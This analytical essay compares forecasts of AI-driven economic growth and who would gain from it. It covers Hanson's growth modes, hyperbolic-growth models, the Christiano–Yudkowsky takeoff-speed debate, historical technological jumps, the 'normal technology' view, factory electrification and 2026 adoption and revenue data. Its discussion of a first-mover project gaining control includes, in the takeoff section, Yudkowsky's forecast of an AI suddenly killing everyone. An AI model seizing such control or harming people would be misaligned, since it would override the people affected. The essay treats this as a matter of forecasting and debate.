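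In the formula, total growth is a weighted average of the two modes' growth, and the new mode's weight is yᵃ/(xᵃ + yᵃ). Hanson's estimate of a for the change from hunting to farming was 2.4, so farming's weight was only 0.4% when it was a tenth the size of hunting and 99.6% when it was ten times the size. This makes sense, since farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. For the change from farming to industry, his estimate was 0.094, so the new mode's weight goes only from 45% to 55% over the same range. Better farming released workers for industry, and industry supplied better tools to farms.

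With this formula, three modes fitted the data slightly better than the four added curves had, with an average error of 1.7%.

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest | Growth in world output it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 590-fold |

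Hanson's date for industry, 2020, is much later than the first factories because he estimated a slow transition. Halfway through it, industry's growth counts for half of the total, so the economy doubles every 12 or 13 years rather than every 6.3. The actual doubling time when he wrote was roughly 15 years. He suggested that the new mode might really be the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists, because the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, long before the whole economy grew that fast.

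To estimate what might come next, Hanson assumed that another change would resemble the earlier ones. Farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. He also compared hunting with the growth of animal brains. The largest brains had doubled in size about every 34 million years, and hunting grew about 150 times as fast. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these three ratios gave new doubling times of 1.3, 2.3 and 2.1 weeks, respectively.

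The precision that Hanson found remarkable in this estimate is misleading, because the estimate relies on three cases and brain size isn't economic output. His simpler sum of four curves gave doubling times ranging from under three weeks to four years. Some of his calculations dated the change to 1976 or 1996, which had already passed, and others to between 2067 and 2120. When he tested the method by fitting the curves only to data from before 1900, the four-curve version predicted 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The version he preferred predicted 22-fold growth because it put industry's arrival forty years too late. In the abstract of the paper's final version, Hanson wrote that the evidence only "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

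Even on a cautious reading, the world economy could change very suddenly. If output started doubling every 2.3 weeks, it would grow by more in six years than in the previous two million. Hanson nevertheless expected only moderate inequality between those who adopted the new mode first and everyone else. The growth paper can't support that expectation, because it uses world totals, which would be the same whether one project or a million firms produced the output.

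### One accelerating curve

Others see the same history as a single curve with no separate modes. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted such a curve to two thousand years of world population. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, writes their rule as

growth rate = s × yᴮ,

where y is the size of the population or economy, and s and B are constants. If B is zero, growth is exponential and the doubling time never changes. If B is above zero, a bigger economy grows faster, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The curve then reaches infinity on a definite date. Von Foerster and his colleagues put it at Friday 13 November 2026, apparently as a joke. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

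The economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation for this pattern in 1993. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and for most of history higher output supported more people. Since everyone can use an idea once somebody has it, a larger population has more new ideas for each person to use. Kremer's explanation works without treating farming or industry as a separate kind of growth.

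Roodman applied the rule to world output since 10,000 BC and added random shocks, such as epidemics, whose effects carry forward. He estimated B at 0.55, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next takes about 14 and the one after that about 9, and all the doublings after the first take about 43 years in total. In his fitted model, the median year in which output reaches infinity is 2047. Roodman takes this as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth make it seem, though he does not believe output will become infinite.

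His own tests also give some support to separate modes. As he explained for Open Philanthropy, he fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated many paths from there. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of them. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also unusually high, even after he included the earlier data. The industrial revolution therefore looks like more than an ordinary fluctuation on a smooth curve. But growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts.

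In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano argued for the single curve by listing how long world output took to double. Starting in AD 1, the doublings took about 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20 years. He pointed out that about half of the doublings fall in periods of rapid acceleration, so such periods are a normal part of history when time is measured in doublings. The end of the list fits the curve less well, because growth had slowed for forty years when he wrote. He expected acceleration to return at some point, with doublings taking 10, 5, 2 and then 1 year, but had little idea when.

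Hanson had also tried fitting a single curve to the data. The best fit reached infinity in 2004 and missed the data by 10% on average, compared with less than 2% for his modes. But his modes had eight adjustable numbers, whereas a curve like Roodman's needs three, and a model with more adjustable numbers usually fits better even when it is wrong.

The researcher Ben Garfinkel thinks the early data are too poor to choose between the two. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The archaeological data he looked at mostly did not show steady acceleration and were at least weak evidence against it. He accepted that growth rose around the industrial revolution, but he found almost nothing to show that this continued an older trend, and a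 one-off change fitted the data at least as well.

Small errors in old population figures have large effects on estimated growth rates. Suppose historians estimate that world population doubled between AD 1 and 1500. If the true figure for AD 1 was up to 1.5 times higher or lower than they think, the doubling time could be anywhere from about 950 to 3,600 years. A doubling time of 950 years would mean growth had clearly sped up since ancient times, but 3,600 years might not.

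Christiano granted this point in his reply to Garfinkel. He still preferred the single curve, because it is simpler and because growth has clearly accelerated since 1500, the period with better data. He added that even smooth growth can look like a jump in world totals. If a small group grows much faster than everyone else, the world total hardly changes until the group makes up a large part of it, and then the total speeds up quickly. Hanson describes a new mode the same way, so the two accounts are more similar than their equations make them look.

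Garfinkel's objection is convincing about the period before 1500, and it weakens any forecast that depends on the shape of the whole curve. But it does not rule out another acceleration. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that Hanson's modes and the single curve both lead to explosive growth within about a century if past patterns continue. Neither pattern has to continue, and the post concedes that there is no strong reason for growth modes to arrive on any particular schedule.

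### What first movers gained

Hanson's claim that gains will be widely shared depends mainly on what happened to the groups that started each change. In *Outside View of Singularity*, a 2008 post on Overcoming Bias, he argued that the advantage of going first has shrunk with each change. The first humans displaced every related species. Early farmers, he told Open Philanthropy in 2016, gained a significant but not decisive advantage, because other groups could copy farming or trade with them fairly quickly. Britain started the industrial revolution but gained little compared with the rest of western Europe, although western Europe gained a good deal compared with everyone else.

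Britain's advantage did not last, even though Parliament banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted machinery exports until 1843. The export restrictions could do little because people who understood the machines still left. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left for the United States in 1789 and built spinning machines in Rhode Island largely from memory.

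Two of Hanson's three explanations for the shrinking advantage are that people share information better than they used to and that groups depend on each other more. When groups cannot copy each other, a new idea spreads only as the group that has it replaces the others, as happened with early humans. Dependence also makes replacement harder. Britain could not easily displace the European countries it traded with, and according to the 2016 notes, Europe likewise needed trade with the rest of the world.

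Hanson's remaining explanation is that if a first mover's head start lasts for a fixed fraction of a doubling time, it now contains fewer generations in which to outgrow others. Assuming 25 years per generation, a doubling took about 9,000 generations under hunting and 36 under farming, and takes less than one under industry. Hanson warned that this explanation is sensitive to the length of a generation, which AI could change enormously. If an AI took an hour to copy, a two-week doubling time would contain 336 generations.

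The same history also includes much displacement. Other human species survive only as fragments of DNA in living people. Farmers took over most of the land hunters had used, and only small groups of hunter-gatherers remain. European countries conquered much of the world while trading with it, so dependence on trade did not protect the people they colonised. A first mover can take a moderate share of the world's income and still do terrible harm to latecomers.

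Hanson treats human origins as a special case because other species could neither copy people nor trade with them. Hunters could copy farmers and trade with them, and many became farmers themselves. This is a good answer, and it implies that how much latecomers lose depends on whether they can copy or trade. It is less reassuring about industry, because many societies could in principle have copied European methods but lost their independence before they did.

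A reader of the 2008 post raised another difficulty. Farming and industrial methods are hard to hide, because neighbours can see the crops and buyers can take machines apart, but a company can keep an AI's code on its own servers and sell access to the results. The advantage of going first would keep shrinking only if AI methods spread through employees, publications and products about as easily as spinning machines did, or if the leader needed its suppliers and customers too much to cut them off.

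## The case for fast progress without sudden jumps

Christiano expects AI to make the world economy grow many times faster than today, but he does not expect one project to get there while everyone else is far behind. He gave two reasons in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). A worse version of a machine is easier to build than a better one, so somebody usually builds it first. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would also have almost as large an effect on the world. So by the time anyone builds the extremely powerful one, people will already be using its predecessors and making money from them.

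Christiano explains how investment closes the gaps in a longer version of the essay, which Yudkowsky answered passage by passage in a published 2021 exchange. Suppose a company can raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise $5 billion for an AI that could only transform the world, because the investors would have had six months of enormous profits. A rival could also have spent less on an earlier AI that gave it a large military advantage, and used that advantage against the later project. Any large gap between what AI could do and what anyone has built is an opportunity for profit, so investors should fill it before it is large enough to give one project control.

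People often call this view "slow takeoff", which is misleading because the progress it describes is fast. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a blog essay, compares such progress to the side of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only slightly higher than the point a millimetre away.

### The doubling test

Christiano turned his view into a test based on world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year. He predicts a complete four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it doubles. He also predicts an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. The present doubling time is about 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the dispute. If output doubles in T years, it grows by 2^(1/T) − 1 a year, which gives these rates:

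| Time for world output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years (about the present rate) | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9.1% |
| 4 years | 18.9% |
| 2 years | 41.4% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Suppose growth in successive years is 3%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 40%, 60% and 100%. Output grows 2.4-fold over the four years from 15% to 40%, so a four-year doubling is complete before the final year, and Christiano would be right. He would be wrong if growth stayed at 3% until the year output doubled. On Roodman's curve, where each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last, rivals and governments would have more than five years to react between the end of the four-year doubling and the start of the first one-year doubling.

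Yudkowsky expects the test to fail. In 2021, he thought the most likely course was growth of about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone, with no period of very fast growth first. One of his reasons was that regulation would keep useful AI out of the economy. Later in the exchange, speaking with Christiano and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, he gave the example of a driverless car that copes with 99% of road situations and is worth almost nothing. Cotra replied that huge gains could come from less regulated industries, such as chip design, manufacturing and shipping.

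Christiano himself thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people could not or would not use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day became willing. Slow adoption can therefore make the test fail even if AI's abilities have improved steadily. The test can also succeed when a single project produces most of the new output, because world output is the total of everyone's production.

### Why jumps happen where few people work

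Christiano accepts that technologies sometimes improve in sudden jumps, but he expects this mainly in fields that few people work in, where a well-funded newcomer can quickly make improvements that nobody has tried. He thought AlphaGo was possible because so little money had gone into Go programs before DeepMind arrived.

Christiano also tried to measure how far ahead of schedule DeepMind was. Go programs had been improving by about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. DeepMind put its strongest program about 3,200 points above a 2012 system. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took about five, which put DeepMind about 11 years ahead. Christiano lowered this to about 10 years to account for better hardware and for ratings that exaggerate differences at the top. His estimate at the start of the conversation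 was about five years, so he had moved some way towards Yudkowsky's view.

Christiano expects general AI to be different because far more people will be trying to build it. He guessed in 2021 that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research, and he expected this to reach something like trillions before AI transformed the economy. Yudkowsky agreed that spending would be evidence. He said single projects costing more than $50 billion would start to make the world look like the one Christiano describes, and that spending of $10 trillion would be perhaps 20 times more likely on Christiano's view than on his own.

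They argued at length over two historical cases. Yudkowsky pointed out that the Wright brothers had not built an earlier aeroplane that flew 80% slower. They went from gliders to the powered Wright Flyer in 1903. Christiano replied that the Flyer had to get much better before it mattered to anyone but enthusiasts. Few people had worked on flight early on because the first machines were bound to be nearly useless, and as aeroplanes became useful, flying grew into an industry with many competitors. This is a good answer for inventions that start out weak. The first powered flight was a jump in what machines could do, but it made almost no difference to transport.

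Atomic bombs are harder for Christiano to explain, because the first ones destroyed cities. He called nuclear weapons the biggest exception to his rule. He argued that the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, took years and tens of billions of dollars in today's money, and that the United States was outspending nearly everyone else on weapons. He then corrected himself, saying that the United States accounted for only about 35% of the world's munitions spending, and the Manhattan Project for a couple of per cent of American spending.

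The correction weakens Christiano's argument more than he acknowledged. Two per cent of 35% is 0.7%, so a project with less than a hundredth of the world's munitions budget produced the largest jump in the history of explosives. Weapons were as crowded a field as any in the 1940s. The project was still far too expensive for a small team, which supports Christiano against the older picture of an AI built in a basement. But the example doesn't support the claim that heavy spending across a field prevents jumps within it.

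### Thresholds

The atomic bomb was a sudden jump for a physical reason. In a nuclear chain reaction, each atom that splits releases neutrons that may split others. If each splitting causes 0.999 more on average, a reaction that begins with a million splittings has about 45 in its 10,000th generation. If each causes 1.001 more, it has about 22 billion. Yudkowsky thinks AI self-improvement may work this way, so that a slightly better design could make the difference between improvements that die out and improvements that grow explosively.

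Christiano answers that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it. He expects AI to take over AI research around when it works as fast as people do. If people have been doubling AI's output every year, the first doubling after the takeover might take six months and the second three. For a doubling to take ten seconds instead, AI would have to go from contributing much less than people to contributing vastly more without spending any time in between.

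Christiano's answer is better supported, because people already use AI to write software and nobody has shown that its usefulness is limited until it crosses some threshold. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* also identifies a flaw in the neutron comparison. An AI keeps its improvements, whereas neutrons disappear, so an AI that improves itself slowly can keep doing so. There could still be another kind of threshold, because automating some research tasks might be useless until the AI can do all of them.

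In 2018, Christiano considered the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument against his view. He replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science or designing tools, so a small change could have made them much better at both. AI developers do select for usefulness, he argued, so they would find such a change early. The essay on the dispute compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales leap when it finally sets one up, but a company that cared about profit would have done so years earlier.

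Yudkowsky answered that the human case still proves that such changes exist. Christiano explained why evolution missed such a large gain for so long, but even developers who want one can miss it if they have never thought of the method.

### A new method can be an uncrowded field

Christiano's rule depends on where one field ends and another begins. In 1903, many people were building balloons and airships, so flight in general was fairly crowded, but heavier-than-air flight was not. AI is crowded today, but if a small group invents a new way of building it, only that group is working on the method, and the rule permits a large jump. Anyone could say afterward that the rule had held because the new method was an uncrowded field. Unless someone fixes the boundaries in advance, the rule doesn't exclude the scenario Byrnes expects.

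Crowding may be a result of smooth progress as well as a cause. A field with many small, profitable improvements attracts a lot of workers because ordinary researchers can find them and get paid, while a field that needs one difficult idea attracts few. The number of people now working on AI is therefore much better evidence of what kind of progress is available today than of whether a different kind remains to be found.

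Christiano replies that new technologies usually start out worse than the ones they replace. In important fields, people notice a new technology and invest in it well before it overtakes the old one, as they did with solar power and digital computers. If AI follows this pattern, a new method would change who leads, but competitors could see the change coming. How much warning they get depends on the time between the idea and a working system, which tends to be shorter for software than for hardware. A team that kept its early results private would give its rivals even less warning.

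Christiano is not certain about any of this. He put the chance of a fast takeoff, in which the world economy fails his doubling test, at about one in three.

### Jumps in past technologies

Christiano said that his argument seemed to have "a great historical track record". In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) examined 37 technological trends for AI Impacts, a research project set up to study such questions. She and her colleagues found ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at once. They called these jumps "large" and "robust", using "robust" to mean that a jump did not depend heavily on how they did the calculation. AI Impacts found another five robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. A list that AI Impacts (2015) updated until 2021 has 53 events that were smaller or less robust than the ten.

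The researchers measured a jump in years by comparing it with the earlier trend. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and an invention raised it by 50 at once, the jump equals 25 years of progress. For technologies that had been improving by a steady percentage, they used that percentage instead. A tenfold improvement equals about 231 years of progress in a field that had been improving by 1% a year, but less than nine years in one improving by 30% a year. AI has been improving quickly, so even a very large advance might not count as a century of progress. This measure is good for finding surprises but poor for judging how far a leader would pull ahead, because a tenfold lead may be just as useful in a fast-improving field as in a slow one.

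Nuclear weapons are the largest jump that AI Impacts describes in detail. Their gain in explosive power per kilogram equalled about 7,000 years of earlier progress, according to *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2025). But early nuclear weapons were not clearly better than TNT or ammonium nitrate in explosive power per dollar.

The two measures support different sides of the dispute. Christiano's argument is about what people get for their money, and on that measure earlier investors had no obvious gap to fill. But a single aircraft could carry an atomic bomb, while the same explosive power in TNT was too heavy for any aircraft. Power per kilogram mattered at least as much as cost for military advantage. Yudkowsky had predicted this difficulty in 2021, when he said there must be some graph on which nuclear weapons look like business as usual.

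The researchers also went looking for jumps, so technologies that improved steadily had little chance of entering the sample. Finding 10 events in 37 trends therefore does not mean that about a quarter of technologies jump. Discover reported that the researchers at one stage offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples. According to *A prior for technological discontinuities*, somebody would suggest a technology that might have jumped, and the researchers would check it briefly. They then collected data on the promising cases, kept those with more than ten years of unexpected progress, and picked out the large and robust ones.

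The same post offers a rough correction. Its author looked at 50 technologies and thought 12 had undergone big jumps. If a more thorough check confirmed a third of those, 4 in 50, or 8%, would have a large and robust jump, and the author suspected even 8% was too high. There are also errors in the other direction. One invention can cause jumps in many trends, and a researcher can define as many similar trends as they like. Yudkowsky suspected that people who like smooth graphs seek out industries that have them.

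Even with these problems, the study supports Christiano's claim that large jumps are exceptional. It also shows that they happen often enough to make his one-in-three estimate for a fast takeoff more sensible than ruling one out. The count alone cannot show that jumps are rarer in crowded fields, which is the part of his argument that matters most for AI.

### The Olympiad forecasts

The two men spent much of the 2021 exchange looking for something to bet on, which was hard because Yudkowsky also expected most trends to continue until shortly before the end. They eventually found a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano put the chance of an AI performing at gold-medal level by 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more.

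In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had reached that level. Both solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but he too had considered the result unlikely. He had given it about twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had trusted both equally should afterwards favour Yudkowsky by about 2 to 1 on questions of this kind.

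Those questions are about how soon AI will reach a given ability, and it can do so sooner than expected without any jump. DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points at the 2024 Olympiad, one point short of gold, though they took up to three days on some problems. A rise from 28 to 35 points in a year is fast, but it has the kind of predecessor that Christiano's argument requires. Two competing companies also reached gold within days of each other, as he would expect in a crowded field.

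## The case that slow adoption decides who gains

Narayanan and Kapoor think test results such as an Olympiad medal reveal little about when AI will change the economy or who will benefit. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they predict that the large economic effects will take decades, because people have to turn AI into useful products and then change how they work. They still expect AI to matter a great deal, since they use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet.

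They divide the process into stages. Invention is the development of new methods, and innovation is the development of products that use them. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, often along with changes to jobs, organisations and laws. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the slides for a talk on the paper, Narayanan used programming as an example. Large language models are the invention, an AI code editor is the product, and people who create simple apps with the editor are early adopters.

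Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano argue mostly about invention. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that methods may improve suddenly, but they think the stages after invention would spread the effects over many years. If they are right, a large advance in architecture might change which company has the best model without quickly changing the economy.

### A speed limit at each stage

Developers can improve a product quickly only if they can test it quickly and cheaply. The AI system AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars also improved through a feedback loop, in which better cars collected better data, but this took more than two decades because every mistake on a real road could hurt someone. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many other products to develop slowly for a related reason. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so developers may have to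 learn it separately in each industry, and sometimes in each firm.

Test scores can hide this work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the US bar exam, but the exam mostly covers knowledge of the law. Preparing a legal filing also requires judgement, and because there is no single correct filing, it is much harder to test whether an AI does it well.

Where mistakes are dangerous, adoption is slower still. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used decades-old statistical methods. Hospitals had good reason for caution after Epic, a maker of medical records software, introduced a tool for predicting sepsis. The tool did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which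 doctors do when they suspect sepsis.

People may use a product very little even when it is safe and easy to get. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study behind these figures estimated that it raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies a 25% improvement during the hours when people used it.

A sudden advance can have gradual effects if people adopt it slowly. Suppose a new method makes people 25% more productive whenever they use it. If people use it for 2% of working hours, it raises total productivity by 0.5%. If its use grows to 50% of hours over twenty years, the gain reaches 12.5%, which adds about 0.6 percentage points a year to growth.

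The twenty years are the disputed part of this example. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) supports a slow estimate with the case of "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering. Almost a year after these models appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on a given day. Use rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched between models automatically. A change to the product removed most of this barrier in about a year, so the case of thinking models supports the guide's distinction between having access to a tool and using it, but not its timescale of decades.

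A very capable AI might also do much of the work of adoption itself. It could connect a firm's old computer systems, learn unwritten rules by watching employees, or take over an entire job as a new remote worker would. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many barriers are outside the AI and that better technical design cannot remove them. They point to air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the drawbacks. Their reply is convincing for fields like this, where old institutions are hard to replace, but less so where a new company can organise itself around AI from the start and take customers from slower companies. In a footnote, they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself repeatedly.

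### Why electric factories took forty years

The best-known historical example of slow adoption is the electrification of American factories. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the Stanford economic historian Paul David used it to explain why computers had so far done little for measured productivity. According to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, David noted that around 1900, two decades after the light bulb, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving factory machines.

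Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machines in 1883. In the table below, the shares up to 1909 come from horsepower figures compiled by Atack and Bateman in *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*, and the later shares come from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999).

| Year | Share of factory power from electric motors |
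|---|---|
| 1899 | 4.5% |
| 1904 | 12% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | just over 50% |
| 1929 | nearly 80% |

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes the steam-powered system that the motors replaced. One engine turned long steel shafts that hung from the factory ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were working, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room.

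Factory owners first used electricity simply to replace the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old pulleys and shafts. This let the mill use power from a dam upriver, but the factory worked much as before. Owners later divided their machines into groups, each with a motor and a shorter shaft. The largest gains came with "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor.

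Unit drive made the overhead shafts unnecessary, so owners could build lighter, single-storey factories and place machines in the order the product moved through them. They could also rearrange one department without shutting down the rest. But they had to rebuild the factory to get all of this, and rebuilding didn't pay while the old plant still worked. Electricity from power companies also stayed fairly expensive until about 1914 to 1917. Owners built many new plants in the 1920s, when electricity was cheaper and conditions favoured investment.

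Productivity then rose very quickly. For about thirty years, manufacturing output had grown by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital used. Between 1919 and 1929, it grew by more than 5% a year on the same measure. In Devine's figures, output rose by 64% over the decade while hours worked fell by 5%. The improvement appeared in 13 of 14 major industry groups, as one would expect from a general-purpose technology, meaning one that many industries use and that needs further inventions in each.

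Besides electricity, David and Wright cite the end of mass immigration from Europe as a cause of the surge. Afterwards, hourly wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier, which gave employers more reason to save labour and keep reliable workers. It is therefore hard to say how much of the surge came from redesigned factories, although industries that electrified more also got more output from their capital.

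The example supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about the need to reorganise more than it supports any particular length of delay. Much of the delay came from buildings and steam engines that were still worth using, whereas a firm can start using AI software without altering its building. The economist Paul Krugman accepts the comparison but thinks economists should give equal weight to the productivity boom after the Second World War, which did not depend on radical new technologies, and to the boom from information technology, which faded early. Firms may wait a long time for a new technology to pay off and then gain less than they hoped.

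Electrification also provides evidence about who gains. Most of the benefit went to firms that found good ways to use electric motors, to their workers and to people who bought cheaper goods, and it did not depend on owning a patent for the motor. Henry Ford was deliberately open about how his assembly lines worked, so other manufacturers could copy them.

### Countries that spread technology

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, applies similar reasoning to countries. Narayanan and Kapoor name him as an influence. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that a country gains more economic power by spreading a general-purpose technology throughout its economy than by inventing it or dominating the industry that makes it.

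A country might gain more by using AI than by selling it. Suppose one country's AI companies earn $100 billion a year from customers abroad. Another country invents nothing, but using AI makes its $20 trillion economy 2% more productive. The second country gains $400 billion a year, four times as much.

Ding's historical cases include the rise of the United States before the First World War. Germany led the world in the new chemical industry, but the United States overtook Britain economically as it spread machine tools and standardised parts through many kinds of manufacturing. In the late twentieth century, many people expected Japan to overtake the United States because of its success in consumer electronics and memory chips. Japan didn't, and Ding gives much of the credit to the wider use of computers across American industry.

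He attributes these outcomes largely to skills. A country needs a few brilliant scientists to make a discovery, but many ordinary engineers to adapt it to mines, farms and offices. This implies that a country could trail in building the best AI models and still gain more than the leader if it trained more people to use them well.

The argument is persuasive about long-run income, but it relies on a few cases. The United States had a very large home market and plentiful natural resources, so the spread of technology explains only part of its rise. Ding's theory also assumes that the country in second place can get the technology. A country could build an electric generator from copper and iron, but the most advanced AI chips come from very few factories, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022.

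### How much innovators keep

In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated how the value of new technology divides between innovators and everyone else. He studied "Schumpeterian" profits, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, which firms make when they can keep some of the return from innovation. If a firm finds a way to make a $100 product for $80 and can still charge $100, it keeps the whole $20 saving. If competition forces the price down to $81.40, the firm keeps $1.40, or 7% of the saving, and buyers get the other 93%.

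Nordhaus used data on American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He reasoned that when productivity rose, profits would rise strongly if innovators kept most of the savings they created, but prices would fall instead if competition passed the savings on. He estimated that innovators keep about 7% of the value at first, and that this profit then falls by about 20% a year as others copy the innovation or improve on it. According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, innovators keep about 2.2% over an innovation's whole life, so nearly all the benefit goes to other people.

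The two rates combine as follows. Suppose an innovation saves society $1 billion a year forever, and money received later counts for 9% less each year. The total benefit is worth $1 billion/0.09, or about $11.1 billion today. The innovator starts with $70 million a year, which shrinks by 20% a year, so its profits are worth $70 million/(0.09 + 0.20), or about $241 million. That is 2.2% of the total. (The 9% is an illustrative choice that happens to reproduce Nordhaus's figure.)

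The alchemist in Nordhaus's title expects to get rich by turning lead into gold and forgets that plentiful gold would be cheap. Nordhaus thought investors in internet companies might have made the same mistake. According to NBER, the stock market value of "new economy" firms rose by roughly $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000. In Nordhaus's example, that rise makes sense if the firms could keep 90% of the value of a sudden rise in their productivity growth, about forty times the share he found for innovators in general.

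The conclusion that the share is small is more reliable than the exact figure of 2.2%. In a reply published by Econlib (2004), the writer could not follow how Nordhaus had reached that figure and advised against treating it as firmly established. The writer was not surprised that the share was small, because company profits are only 10% to 15% of national output and much of that is an ordinary return on buildings and equipment.

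AI developers might keep more of the value they create than the average innovator does. Few companies can afford to train the best models, and customers who build their systems around one model may find it expensive to switch. Developers can also keep their methods secret while selling the results. But a competitor may release a similar model within months, and people can download some good models for free. The table repeats the rough calculation for a developer that keeps 30% of the value at first.

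| Share kept at first | How fast it wears away | Share kept over time |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 20% a year | 2.2% |
| 30% | 20% a year | 9.3% |
| 30% | 100% a year | 2.5% |

(At a continuous rate of 100% a year, 37% of the original profit is left after a year.) With fast copying, a developer that starts with four times the usual share ends up with almost exactly the usual amount. How much developers keep therefore depends heavily on how far competitors lag behind the leader.

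### Firms' use of AI in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a new breakthrough should not make people doubt their view, so the best evidence against it would be a rapid change in how firms work. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI, and the share that said yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026).

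This is an increase of about six percentage points a year. The electric share of factory power grew by about two points a year between 1899 and 1909, and by nearly three in the 1920s. AI therefore seems to be spreading at least twice as fast, but the comparison overstates AI's lead, because a firm may count as an AI user if a few employees use a chatbot, while the electric share measures how much of the power electric motors supplied. Even at the present pace, AI would take more than nine years to reach 78% of firms.

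Large firms have moved faster. McKinsey, a consulting company, found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with several steps), up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on their operating profits stayed at 37%.

Slow adoption could explain the McKinsey result, but so could price competition. If competing firms all save money with AI and then cut their prices, their customers gain and their profits hardly change. Nordhaus's work suggests that this happens often. The survey also counts how many firms report an effect, not how large it is, so those 37% could be gaining more than they did a year ago.

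Programming provides better evidence because researchers can follow the work from one stage to the next. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, because someone still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it. Some of the extra code may also be worth little. But the finding covers a period when people were still learning to use these tools, and it doesn't show that the other steps will stay slow if AI gets better at them too.

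### What AI companies earn

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than any of this would suggest. OpenAI's finance chief said its annualised revenue was over $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024, Sherwood News reported in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). The Business Times put it above $40 billion in August 2026, and Axios, in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), put it near $70 billion in late September. Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

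| Company and date | Annualised revenue | How reliable the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | over $20 billion | from the company, unaudited |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | over $40 billion | press report, unaudited |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | near $70 billion | unnamed sources, unaudited |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | over $65 billion | one unnamed source, unaudited |

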